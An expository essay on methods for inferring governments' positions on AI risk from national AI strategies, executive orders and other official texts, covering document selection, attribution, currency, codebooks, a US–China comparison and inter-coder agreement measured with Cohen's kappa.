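# Inferring governments' positions on AI risk from published documents and from direct questions

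## What it means to infer a government's position from a document

Governments publish many documents about artificial intelligence (AI), including strategies, laws, ministers' speeches, press releases and summit statements. Researchers read these texts to determine governments' positions on AI risk and compare countries. The method is inexpensive, and anyone can repeat it because the texts are public. It is also indirect. A claim such as "country X worries about losing control of AI" is about a government, but the evidence for it is text, and inferring one from the other requires several assumptions. Asking the government directly removes some of those assumptions but introduces others.

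### National AI strategies and the people who write them

Much of this research relies on national AI strategies, which are official documents setting out a government's aims and plans for developing, using and governing AI. Most observers regard Canada's, published in 2017, as the first. In *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) searched 205 states and found 95 strategies as of the end of 2025, with another 30 in preparation. They counted only documents that were strictly about AI and covered the whole country. Documents with titles like "action plan" or "policy framework" could qualify, but general digital strategies and plans for one part of the state, such as the AI strategy of Canada's armed forces, did not.

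Other lists give different totals. Bjurman Bergman and Appaya (2025), in *Devising a Strategic Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, a World Bank handbook for officials producing such a strategy, put the number at over 75. Faveri and Bhasin found that existing lists were either out of date or used a different definition. A country can also have an AI policy without a strategy. The handbook describes governments that rely on executive orders, rules for single sectors, voluntary codes or a chapter in a broader digital plan.

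Galindo, Perset and Sheeka (2021) found in *An overview of national AI strategies and policies* that the ministries that most often lead the drafting of national AI strategies are those for information technology and communications, for economics or finance, and for education, science and innovation. In Estonia, the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications wrote the strategy. Ministries seldom work alone. Egypt's cabinet set up a national council of independent experts and members from across the government. Nigeria's communications ministry and its partners brought more than 120 researchers, company staff and civil society representatives to a four-day workshop, which produced the first draft. According to Bjurman Bergman and Appaya, many governments also take technical help from outside bodies, including UNESCO, the United Nations Development Programme and the World Bank. A researcher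 who infers a government's position from its strategy is therefore usually reading the work of a group, some of whose members may not work for the government.

Strategies are still well suited to comparison because many governments have written one, they cover the same subject in roughly the same form, and they are easy to find. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, keeps an online repository of AI policies from more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations. Governments supply part of it. For example, a national contact point added the British entry, the OECD's *National AI Strategy* (2025), and an OECD analyst later updated it.

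Political scientists have read texts, mostly party manifestos, in this way for decades. The Manifesto Project, the largest such effort, has hand-labelled over three million sentences from about 5,000 manifestos. Language models have since made the work much cheaper. Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Analyze Political Texts through Natural Language Understanding*, had several models summarise and score 235 manifestos in 21 languages on six issues, and the averaged scores correlated highly with the ratings of country specialists. This precedent is only partly encouraging, because parties write manifestos to tell voters where they stand, while governments write AI strategies largely to attract investment, train people and coordinate their own departments. A government's position on catastrophic risk, if it has one, may appear in its strategy only in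 passing.

Researchers still draw conclusions about governments' views of risk from national strategies. In an early example, *How different countries view artificial intelligence*, researchers for the US think tank Brookings went through 34 national plans totalling more than 1,700 pages. They concluded that the plans "revealed similar conceptions of risk", chiefly about regulating systems that fail, about social inequality and about transparency. More recently, in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) read 35 speeches, press releases and statements from African governments and the African Union, along with national strategies. They argue that these governments pay close attention to AI's opportunities and comparatively little to its safety. They note that their analysis covers how governments publicly present AI and does not measure what those governments implement.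 But they also write that optimism shapes what governments "perceive as requiring governance in the first place". Public statements support this claim about perception much less directly than they support the claim about presentation.

### Four things "the government's view" can mean

It is easy to infer too much from a document because "the government's view" can mean at least four things, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

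| Meaning | Example of a claim | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Public commitment | X has undertaken to guard against loss of control | An authoritative text or statement that names the risk |
| Private belief | X's ministers think loss of control is likely enough to worry about | Internal assessments, minutes, confidential interviews |
| Preference over outcomes | X would accept slower progress in AI for a lower risk of losing control | Choices in which X had to give up one thing to get the other |
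| Plan of action | X will test advanced systems for this risk before their release | Measures with a responsible body, a budget and a date |

Documents are most useful as evidence of public commitment. A government's position is what the government, as a body, is committed to saying or seeking on a defined question at a given date, and a published text can establish that fairly well. In *Role of the state and responsibility in governing artificial intelligence*, Djeffal, Siewert and Wurster (2022) emphasize that governments use AI strategies both to set objectives and measures for reaching them, and to signal commitment to the firms, researchers and other groups involved in AI.

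A government's private belief is harder to infer, partly because beliefs are held by particular people or groups within it. A prime minister, a security adviser and the technical staff of a digital ministry may hold three different opinions on whether AI could escape human control. Specialists disagree too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, describes expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control as one that "varies greatly". A cabinet may well have never discussed the matter and so have no belief about it, and public documents cannot distinguish this from disagreement among officials.

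A preference is the outcome a government wants, which may differ from the position it states. W. W. Norton's *Interactions*, a chapter of an international relations textbook, defines interests as the way actors rank alternative outcomes and distinguishes them from the choices actors make. Outcomes depend on every actor's choices. China might prefer that Vietnam and Malaysia drop their claims in the South China Sea, but they have refused, and the naval clashes continue. Similarly, a government might want every country to slow down AI development but fund its own laboratories generously because it expects its rivals to race ahead. Someone who read only its spending plans would conclude that it did not care about the risk. Evidence of a government's preferences has to come from situations where it could give up some of one thing to get more of another, such as a treaty negotiation.

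Plans of action are easier to find in a text, provided the reader has a rule for recognising them. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), a study of Canada's strategy *AI for All*, counted a passage as a policy only if it named a definite step, whether already carried out, promised or intended. It excluded broad remarks on the good that AI might do, and found twenty policies. Djeffal and colleagues recorded 1,829 measures in the strategies of 22 countries and the European Union, or about 80 per strategy. A government may not carry out its plans, however. The plans that the Brookings researchers read generally included little or nothing on who would be responsible for carrying them out, or by when. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of research on AI sovereignty, similarly concludes that the studies of strategies it covers are informative about institutional ambitions, but that claims about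 implementation need further evidence.

### The risks a coder may look for

Concern also needs an object. Coding means assigning passages or documents to defined categories so that they can be compared, and a coder who studies AI risk may look for any of four kinds:

- **Misuse:** malicious or careless people use AI to cause serious harm, for example by building biological weapons.
- **Bias and other present harms:** systems already in use treat some groups unfairly, expose personal data or put people out of work.
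- **Loss of control:** AI systems act against human interests and people can no longer correct or stop them.
- **Concentration of power:** a few states or companies gain so much power through AI that nobody else can hold them to account.

Not all researchers divide AI risks this way. Iluobe and Selvan use two categories. "Proximate" safety covers disinformation, surveillance, bias and cybercrime, so it mixes misuse with present harms. "Structural" safety covers concentrated power, weakened democratic oversight and systems that pursue goals at odds with human welfare. They also give each strategy one overall mark for safety. Nigeria's strategy gets the highest mark, and they praise its formal framework for assessing risk. Yet they find that structural concerns receive little attention anywhere in their corpus, so a strategy can get a high mark for safety even if it barely addresses loss of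 control.

Official bodies also focus on different AI risks. South Korea's AI Safety Institute includes loss of control in its mandate, while its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, concentrates on risks such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) draws this contrast and recommends that analysts treat misuse and control risks separately. An analyst who used a single "AI safety" category would put both institutes in it and miss the difference between them.

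### From one sentence to a claim about a country

Suppose country X's strategy contains the sentence "We will ensure that AI is safe and trustworthy." A researcher files it under "AI safety", and the published comparison later includes the claim that country X is concerned about loss of control.

On its own, the sentence is a public commitment with little content. It specifies no action, so it would not count as a policy under the rule in *Conditional Endorsement*. It also names no risk. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of reports by AI committees in US states, coded "there is a risk that individual data is leaked" as a mention of risk, but not "data privacy is important". The sentence from X resembles the second example.

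The two adjectives in X's sentence do not help much. The OECD's 2019 AI principles, which Galindo and colleagues reproduce, ask that AI systems function in a "robust, secure and safe way", a phrase that could apply to a warehouse robot as well as to a superhuman system. In the Canadian strategy, "trustworthy" describes AI products that a certification programme is supposed to help people identify. Such language is also nearly universal. Faveri and Bhasin found the principle of ethical AI use in 68 of the 74 strategies they coded, usually with references to privacy, transparency and trust, so a sentence like X's would hardly distinguish one country from another.

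Some official documents name loss of control explicitly, and *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) collects examples. California's Senate Bill 53 includes it among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of the most advanced models should identify and report. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists it as a systemic risk, which companies must assess and mitigate. Readers can easily go from texts like these to claims about what the lawmakers had in mind.

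From X's sentence the distance is longer. The researcher has to accept six statements in turn, each of which goes a little beyond the text or the statement before it and rests on an assumption of its own:

1. *X's government promises safe and trustworthy AI.* **Attribution assumption:** the document speaks for the government as a whole.
2. *X's other papers are to the same effect.* **Representativeness assumption:** the documents and countries studied stand for those left out.
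3. *The promise is in force today.* **Currency assumption:** the document still holds at the date of the claim.
4. *The promise covers loss of control.* **Equivalence assumption:** the same code means the same thing across countries, languages and readers.
5. *Loss of control matters to X, and matters less to country Y, whose strategy has no such sentence.* **Completeness assumption:** what the document omits, or mentions little, matters little to the government.
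6. *X's government is concerned about loss of control.* **Sincerity assumption:** the document states what the government believes and intends.

The last step also changes the meaning of "view". The first four statements are about a commitment, whereas "concerned" describes a belief or a preference. There is a separate theory about whether a published promise reliably signals a belief or a preference.

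If each of the six assumptions had an 80% chance of holding, and they were independent of one another, all six would hold about 26% of the time. These numbers are only illustrative, and in practice the assumptions are probably not independent. If an assumption fails, X's ministers may still be deeply worried about loss of control, but the sentence in the strategy would be poor evidence of it.

The researcher could instead ask X's government directly: "Does your government regard loss of control over AI systems as a risk that requires action?" The question names the risk, so the researcher doesn't have to infer it from the word "safe", and the reply has a date and a sender. A government without a settled view can say so. The OECD (2026) already asks governments fixed questions like this in the worksheet for its AI Policy Toolkit, where the possible answers to "Does your country have a national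 AI strategy?" range from "No / Don't know" through "Planned" and "In progress" to "Yes / Implemented". The answer depends a lot on how the researcher words the question, and X may never reply. If it does, the reply is another official statement, and the researcher still has to decide whether to believe it.

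## Choosing the documents: who speaks, to whom and for how long

Before reading any documents, a researcher who compares governments' positions has to decide whose texts count as the government's, how old a text may be and which countries to cover. These decisions introduce the attribution, currency and representativeness assumptions, and they partly determine the answer. Careful coding afterwards cannot correct a bad choice of documents.

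### Who speaks for the government

Official texts on AI come from bodies with very different authority. A president or cabinet can usually commit the whole executive, while a ministry can make commitments only within its own field. A regulator's rules show what the state demands of companies, which is a poor guide to what its diplomats would accept in a treaty. In China the Communist Party directs the state, so a resolution of its Central Committee may carry more weight than a ministry's plan.

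Publications close to the state are harder to classify. Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, describe two military examples. *PLA Daily* is the official newspaper of China's armed forces, and analysts read its commentary as a sign of the official line. *Military Review*, a journal of the US Army's university press, prints a notice that its articles give the authors' own views and not necessarily those of the Army or any other agency. A researcher who labelled both "military source" would treat a colonel's personal essay as equivalent to an authorised editorial.

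Most comparisons treat each state as a single actor with one set of aims, as in "China wants" or "the United States fears". Scholars of international relations often simplify this way deliberately, because it makes the behaviour of many states easier to explain. The political scientist Graham Allison showed what the simplification can miss in *Essence of Decision* (1971), which explains the Cuban missile crisis in three ways: as the reasoned choices of unified governments, as the output of organisations following their routines, and as the result of bargaining among officials. The single-actor assumption is safest when one authority has issued a formal text, other departments have cleared it, and nobody with independent power disputes it. It is weakest in federal states, in coalitions, and on new subjects that several departments want to control, as is the case with AI almost everywhere.

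Parts of the same government can differ even on vocabulary, as a recent American case shows. On 29 September 2026, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Donald Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". About ten weeks later Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that officials had mostly complied but that several major agencies were using both terms. The State Department's page on a supply-chain initiative called it a flagship effort on Super Intelligence and then used "AI" four times. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep the old term, and Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would not adopt the new one. Some of the inconsistency is trivial, since half of the twelve projects in one Energy Department announcement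 had "AI" in their names or descriptions. Still, a researcher who wrote that "the United States now calls AI superintelligence" would be wrong about California's state agencies, probably about Congress, and about parts of the cabinet.

The order also makes keyword searches a less reliable way to collect documents. Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the order covers official correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents, that it uses the existing legal definition of AI, and that agencies need not rewrite older texts. A search for "artificial intelligence" will therefore miss some federal documents issued after September 2026. A search for "superintelligence" will return too many, because in US documents the word can now refer to a scheduling program. Most researchers use it to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability, so they might count mentions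 of it as a sign of concern about losing control. A simple count would show American interest in superintelligence rising sharply in October 2026, even though only the label had changed.

International agencies and consultants draft some of the documents that researchers use. In 2018, for example, the consultancies Oxford Insights and C Minds wrote *Towards an AI Strategy in Mexico*, which the British Embassy there had commissioned to inform the country's national strategy. Governments also borrow wording from one another and from common sources such as the OECD's principles. A government that formally adopts someone else's words is still committed to them, so borrowing only slightly weakens a claim about public commitment. It weakens a claim about belief or priority much more, because the emphasis may be the consultant's. Researchers can look for evidence of adoption, such as a signature,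 a cabinet decision or an official number. They can also compare the passage with earlier strategies and international principles, and give less weight to any phrase that appears there word for word.

### When a language model drafts the text

Since 2023, every official has also been able to use AI to draft documents. Atkinson and O'Bryan tried to measure how much governments do this. They collected 3,068 documents from ten public sources, six Chinese and four American, covering 2021 as a baseline and 2024 to 25 April 2026. They ran each document through Pangram, a commercial detector that splits a text into segments, classifies each one, and returns the fraction of the document that appears to be AI-generated.

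In 2021 the averages were at or near zero everywhere. By 2026 four of the ten sources showed a statistically significant signal, meaning the 95% confidence interval excluded zero.

| Source | Kind of text | Average share flagged as AI-written, 2026 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| *PLA Daily* | Commentary | 14% (9–21%) |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Rules, news and commentary from the internet regulator | 13% (7–19%) |
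| China's Ministry of Science and Technology | Work briefings | 11% (2–21%) |
| *Military Review* | Essays | 10% (4–17%) |
| DARPA, the US defence research agency | News | 8% (0–20%) |
| *Federal Register* | US rules, notices and presidential documents on AI | 1% (0–3%) |
| China's State Council | Formal policy documents on AI | 1% (0–2%) |
| Chinese government portal | Official commentary on AI policies | 1% (0–2%) |
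| Chinese ministries | Formal documents on AI | 0% (0–1%) |
| White House science office | News | 0% |

These figures need some caution because Pangram's maker helped to fund the study and the detector has had little independent testing on Chinese. Detectors can also fail on paraphrased text or unfamiliar genres. The zero for the White House science office is based on only five documents. The method also cannot distinguish a text that a model drafted from one that an official wrote and a model then edited.

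The pattern is still useful for deciding what to read closely. Close reading assumes that an official who wrote "controllable" instead of "safe" meant something by the choice. If a language model supplied the word and the official only approved the paragraph, the choice may reflect only which words the model tends to produce. Two governments could even come to sound alike because their staff use the same model. Any commitment in the text still stands, since the official issued it. But inferences from nuance become weaker, especially in commentary and briefings, which analysts often value because they are more discursive than the policies they explain. One item from the internet regulator that Pangram flagged in full was a commentary on a plan to make digital services easier for foreign visitors to use.

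Formal instruments look much safer. The *Federal Register* (the US government's official journal), the State Council's policy documents and the ministries' formal documents all scored 1% or less. A researcher whose argument depends on a particular phrase should look for it there, and should also check whether the same body was using it in 2021, because if so, a person almost certainly chose it first.

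### What the inclusion rules did in one US–China comparison

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) fully report their choice of documents in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, which makes the effect of that choice easy to see. They looked for subjects the two countries could usefully discuss. In April 2024 they gathered 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and read them in their original languages.

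They chose documents from 2023 or later, but went back to 2021 where material was scarce and made exceptions for older texts that remain fundamental, such as China's rules on recommendation algorithms. Government documents had to be national, which excluded texts from Beijing's city government or from California. They made an exception for legal scholars' two widely discussed drafts of a Chinese AI law. The selection included 16 company documents, 13 of them Chinese, but left out international declarations, court decisions and think-tank reports in order to capture how each country sets out its priorities to domestic audiences.

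They then marked 430 passages by the risk or governance approach discussed, and graded how far the two countries agreed on each. Overlap was "strong" if most or all of the material showed the same understanding on both sides, "moderate" if it showed some shared understanding but also key differences, and "weak" if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphases. Two authors graded each case separately and settled disagreements by discussion.

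Of the eight risks tracked, two showed strong overlap: limited transparency to users and poor reliability. Five showed moderate overlap: lack of robustness, bias, lack of interpretability, weak cybersecurity, and "dangerous capabilities", a category ranging from biological weapons to self-replicating models. Only privacy showed weak overlap. There was less agreement on how to govern AI. Overlap was strong on using AI to improve safety and on bringing different stakeholders together, but weak on several approaches, including risk assessment, liability and disclosure.

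Companies supplied 115 of the study's 241 Chinese passages, more than the 82 from party and state bodies. By contrast, 161 of the 189 American passages came from the federal executive. The study therefore compares a largely governmental American set with a Chinese set that mostly comes from outside government. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that company papers do not fully represent national positions, but include them because large companies shape policy, sit on standards bodies and show how regulations work in practice.

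This matters more for some findings than for others. The table lists the main sources cited for some of the findings. Three bodies recur: NIST, the US standards institute; TC260, a Chinese committee that writes cybersecurity standards; and CAICT, a think tank linked to China's industry ministry.

| Finding | Chinese evidence | American evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Limited user transparency (strong) | TC260 standard; 2021 algorithm rules | NIST framework |
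| Poor reliability (strong) | Industry ministry; CAICT | NIST framework |
| Using AI to improve safety (strong) | Papers by the companies Tencent and Zhipu; CAICT evaluation standard | 2023 executive order |
| Bringing stakeholders together (strong) | Rules on synthetic media; authorship of standards; scholars' draft laws | Mostly the 2023 executive order |
| Lack of robustness (moderate) | Paper by the company Alibaba; an industry white paper | NIST framework |
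| External auditing (moderate) | Alibaba paper; a scholars' draft law | Companies' voluntary commitments to the White House |

If only government texts counted, the Chinese evidence for external auditing would disappear, because neither Alibaba nor a group of law professors can commit the state. The strong result on using AI for safety would depend on whether CAICT is part of the government, an awkward question because the study set out to exclude think-tank reports. The result on robustness would depend on whether the white paper counts as a government text. The article calls it an industry document, but its listed author is a national inspection centre. The two strong results on risk would barely change. The article's examples suggest that some findings depend more than others on which documents are included, though the full set of passages may contain other examples.

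Chinese companies' papers are not a fair substitute for government documents on loss of control, although there is some evidence that the companies write what their regulators want. Zeng, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*, compared the usage policies of the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Baidu with China's 2023 rules on generative AI and found that each company's policy covered more than 90% of the risks in the rules. But neither policy mentioned the unsafe operation of autonomous systems, whereas the government's text refers to the use of generative AI in automated control systems and critical infrastructure.

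Excluding international declarations matters most for that risk. Siddiqui and colleagues found "some evidence" in Chinese domestic documents of concern about autonomous, self-replicating models that evade human control, and much wider discussion of it in American ones. Yet both governments signed the Bletchley Declaration at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, which acknowledged potentially catastrophic harm from misuse or loss of control. It is sensible to exclude such declarations because a government may sign one abroad out of politeness and never mention it at home. But a signature is about as clear a public commitment as a government can make. The declaration therefore belongs in a study of what China and the United States have undertaken to say about loss of control, but not in one of what they stress to their own ministries and companies. A study can report both if it keeps them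 separate. It also has to follow the declarations over time, since China did not join the governments' statement at the next summit, in Seoul in 2024.

Zeng and colleagues chose documents by a stricter rule and got different results again. They took eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China, all with at least some binding restrictions on generative AI. For the European Union, they counted 23 categories of risk across the AI Act and the data protection law, but the AI Act attaches mandatory requirements to only 7 of them. The rest appeared largely in recitals, the non-binding passages that explain a European law's purpose. Either count could fairly be reported as the number of risks that concern the EU, but each would give a reader quite a different impression of its position.

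No single inclusion rule is right for every question, so analysts can grade the evidence twice, once with all the documents and once with only those a government has formally adopted, and report which conclusions change.

### How long a document stays current

Much of the American evidence in both studies came from President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, which the Federal Register published as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It was the only American document Zeng and colleagues used. Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, the same day the conference received Siddiqui and colleagues' manuscript. Their article came out in June 2025 with a note that the order was no longer in force.

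The rescission weakens some findings more than others, as the table above indicates. The strong findings on transparency and reliability rest on the NIST framework, a separate voluntary document that the rescission did not withdraw. On the US side, the two strong findings on governance rest largely or wholly on the rescinded order, so most of their US evidence no longer described current policy by the time of publication. Siddiqui and colleagues argue that much of US policy carried over between administrations, including export controls on advanced chips, an active role in setting standards and some willingness to talk to Beijing. That is a reasonable defence of their recommendations about dialogue, but it gives less support to claims about risk, because they also note that the new administration avoided the language of safety. Vice President JD Vance had declared that the AI future "will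 not be won by hand-wringing about safety".

The documents that followed show how quickly a description of the American position can go out of date:

- **23 January 2025:** Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which the Federal Register published as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025).
- **July 2025:** The administration issued America's AI Action Plan. The government's AI website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, summarises it under three headings: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Trump signed three orders on 23 July, on exporting American AI, on permits for data centres and on "woke AI" in government.
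- **24 November 2025:** An order launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific discovery with AI.
- **11 December 2025:** Executive Order 14365, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), took aim at state AI laws. In it Trump recalled having revoked "my predecessor's attempt to paralyze this industry".
- **2 June 2026:** Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). A directive on AI in national security followed within days.
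- **29 September 2026:** Trump signed the order on the term "Super Intelligence".

The June 2026 order is the one most likely to surprise a researcher, because the policy shifted without a change of president. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, reported that it asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess the most advanced models before their release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack, and directs agencies to strengthen federal systems against it. A study finished in May 2026 could have described the administration as chiefly removing constraints on AI companies, and would have needed correcting within weeks. Even someone who opened the new order might have missed the shift,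 since in the first paragraph the administration boasts of refusing to stifle innovation "with overly burdensome regulation". The opening of an executive order often restates a president's general outlook, while the provisions that follow contain the new commitments.

A claim about a government's position should therefore carry two dates: the date of the document, and the last date on which the researcher checked that no one had revoked, replaced or contradicted it. For example: "In April 2024 the US executive was committed to developing standard evaluations of AI systems, under an order that Trump rescinded in January 2025." Three further conventions cover most cases:

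1. If a government has revoked the document, the claim goes in the past tense, however recent the document is.
2. If a new government has taken office and has neither revoked nor reaffirmed the document, the claim names the government that issued it.
3. If a later document deals with only some of the same questions, it replaces the earlier one on those questions alone.

The last of these takes the most work, because it means checking each question separately instead of using the newest text. China's documents need the same care. In 2024 a TC260 safety standard mentioned the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons, but the committee removed the passage in a later draft. The first version is good evidence that somebody in the standards process had raised the danger, but not of what the Chinese government now requires.

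Documents are difficult to check when they move or disappear. Atkinson and O'Bryan found that the website of China's science ministry kept its work briefings only from late 2023 onward, so they had to recover the whole series from the Internet Archive. The ministry's page announcing ethics guidelines in 2025 vanished after they first collected it, along with both files linked from it. A page from the internet regulator was filed under 2024 but had a publication date of July 2025. The American government's own list of AI orders goes from Trump's orders of 2019 and 2020 straight to January 2025, so anyone who relied on it would not learn that Biden's order had existed. Researchers should save a copy of every document on the day they read it and record where they found it.

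### The governments and texts left out

The documents in a study also have to represent those that are missing. Most states are missing from research on national AI strategies. The strategies Faveri and Bhasin coded cover only 36% of the states they searched, and around 80 states had neither a strategy nor one in preparation.

Governments that have not published an AI strategy may still have a position on AI risk. Some govern AI by other means, some may lack the staff to write a strategy, and others may not care. Countries with a strategy probably pay more attention to AI than those without one, so an average across strategies will tend to overstate how much governments in general have thought about its risks. Iluobe and Selvan reduced this problem in their study of African governments by reading speeches and press releases alongside strategies. This brings in more countries, but it means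 comparing texts with very different authority.

The way a researcher finds documents can also bias the result. Siddiqui and colleagues took their government texts from a general database of digital policy and from a 2023 report on the state of AI safety in China by the organisation Concordia AI. The report is a natural starting point for a study of risk, but its documents were collected by looking for attention to safety. They can therefore show what Chinese bodies mean when they discuss safety, but not how often they discuss it. Atkinson and O'Bryan's procedure is better suited to measuring how often, because they searched the Chinese government's policy library for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "large language model", whether or not the documents concerned risk.

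Language similarly limits which documents researchers can use. Siddiqui and colleagues could read Chinese, but many researchers depend on translations, and translators choose what to translate. Several of the Chinese texts in the Siddiqui study exist in English because the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, or individual scholars of Chinese technology policy thought them important. A routine provincial notice or a dull ministry plan is less likely to be translated. An English-only collection will therefore over-represent documents that interested Western analysts, and analysts who work on AI safety are interested in documents about AI safety. Documents from countries that few outsiders study may not be translated at all. Machine translation makes them readable, but researchers still have to find them using search terms in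 the right language.

Governments also withhold documents, especially on national security. American agencies must publish inventories of how they use AI, but the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and national-security uses are exempt. The same departments are likely to hold the most detailed official thinking on cyberattacks, weapons and systems that might act outside human control. On its AI website, the administration lists its June 2026 national-security directive under fact sheets, which are summaries that officials write for the public. Someone comparing published documents could conclude that a government has said little about catastrophic risk when it has classified most of what it has written. More searching would not correct that mistake, but an official who has read the classified papers might at least confirm that they exist. Officials can also answer a question about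 loss of control when their government has no strategy at all.

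## Coding the text: categories, translation and agreement between readers

After choosing their documents, researchers code the text and base their comparison on the codes. Most people who cite the comparison never see the coded passages. Coding relies on the equivalence assumption, and part of this assumption is easy to test, because two people can code the same passages and compare their answers.

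### From passage to data

The unit of analysis is the piece of text that receives a code, which may be a whole document, a paragraph or a sentence. Coding by document counts a strategy with one clause on loss of control the same as a law devoted to the subject, while coding by passage lets long, detailed documents dominate. In the US–China comparison by Siddiqui and colleagues, documents from the US federal executive yielded an average of 18 coded passages each, while those from Chinese state bodies yielded 5. A simple count of passages per document would therefore make the US executive look more than three times as concerned as Chinese state bodies.

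Researchers then write a codebook, which is a list of categories with definitions and instructions for applying them. One detailed codebook for AI policy belongs to the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA), a collection of AI laws, regulations and standards. Researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and at Purdue University launched AGORA in July 2024. *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)* (Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, 2024) describes 77 codes in five domains.

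| Domain | What the codes record | Example of a code |
|---|---|---|
| Risk factors governed | Features of AI systems that make harm more likely | Bias |
| Harms addressed | Damage the document aims to prevent | Harm to physical health or safety |
| Governance strategies | Means of dealing with AI | Evaluation |
| Incentives for compliance | Rewards and penalties | Access to business opportunities |
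| Application domains | Sectors where people use AI | Transportation |

Most codes have a detailed definition, and the more complex ones also have sample passages and keywords. For "evaluation", the keywords include "audit", "red team" and "measure". Under the general rules, annotators must consider only the operative text (the provisions that have legal effect), code what the text states explicitly or clearly and directly implies, and ignore anything unrelated to AI.

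The operative-text rule suits laws better than strategies. Governments often name the dangers that worry them in a preamble, even though it has no legal force, and many national AI strategies have almost no operative text. A researcher who applied this rule when studying positions on loss of control would discard some of the best evidence.

A borrowed codebook may also lack the right category. Arnold and colleagues adapted their risk codes from the NIST framework, and they acknowledge that their American training shaped the taxonomy. When Siddiqui and colleagues borrowed it, they added a code for "dangerous capabilities", which covers both misuse and loss of control. Their single grade of moderate overlap on this code poorly describes both the "quite strong" overlap on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and the much wider American discussion of models that evade human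 control.

A study of loss of control needs a narrower entry, perhaps like this one:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Definition | The passage raises the possibility that AI systems will act against human interests and people will be unable to correct or stop them. |
| Counts | "Advanced systems may come to evade human oversight and cause serious harm." |
| Does not count | "AI must be safe and trustworthy." "A doctor must review every diagnosis." |
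| Borderline | "AI must always remain under human control." Code separately as "human control, no risk named". |

The coders next try the codebook on a few dozen passages, compare their answers and rewrite any definition they understood differently. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, found that clarifying a vague codebook increased agreement among human coders and between humans and language models. The trial passages cannot be used for the final test of agreement because the coders have already discussed them.

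After the trial, at least two people should code the same passages without seeing each other's answers. In AGORA's routine procedure, by contrast, one annotator codes a document, and a second, the "validator", reviews it and discusses any disagreements with the first. This catches mistakes, but people who check someone else's codes tend to accept the doubtful ones, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that the codes are reliable. Arnold and colleagues therefore ran a separate test, in which two annotator–validator pairs with no members in common coded the same 21 documents.

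Finally, the coders settle their disagreements, usually by discussion or by asking a third person. They should measure agreement first, because afterwards it is always 100%. Siddiqui and colleagues did not calculate a formal agreement statistic. Researchers should also keep the original codes. If two careful readers could not agree whether a sentence was about loss of control, the sentence is ambiguous, and a published comparison should not present it as a clear case.

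### Agreement corrected for chance

Suppose two coders read 50 passages and mark whether each one mentions loss of control.

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: yes** | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| **Coder A: no** | 3 | 40 | 43 |
| **Total** | 8 | 42 | 50 |

The coders agree on 45 of the 50 passages, or 90%, but most of that agreement comes from passages that obviously have nothing to do with the subject. Someone who answered "no" for every passage without reading it would agree with Coder A on 43, or 86%.

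Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement that two coders would reach by chance if each gave the same number of yeses and noes as before but scattered them at random:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Coder A says yes to 7 of the 50 passages and Coder B to 8, so by chance both would say yes to 7/50 × 8/50, or about 2% of them. Both would say no to 43/50 × 42/50, or about 72%. Chance agreement is therefore about 74.5%. Observed agreement is 90%, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.745) ÷ (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61. Kappa is 0 when coders agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree, so these coders got about 61% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

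Raw agreement becomes more misleading as a category gets rarer. The coders disagree on five passages in each row of the next table, split two and three as before.

| Both say yes | Both say no | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25 | 90% | 0.80 |
| 5 | 40 | 90% | 0.61 |
| 1 | 44 | 90% | 0.23 |
| 0 | 45 | 90% | −0.05 |

In the last row, the coders never find the same mention of loss of control, yet they could still report 90% agreement. This matters greatly for research on extreme risks, because most passages in most national AI strategies are about skills, investment and data. Coders using a codebook with dozens of categories can have a high overall agreement rate even if they cannot recognise the one category that a claim depends on.

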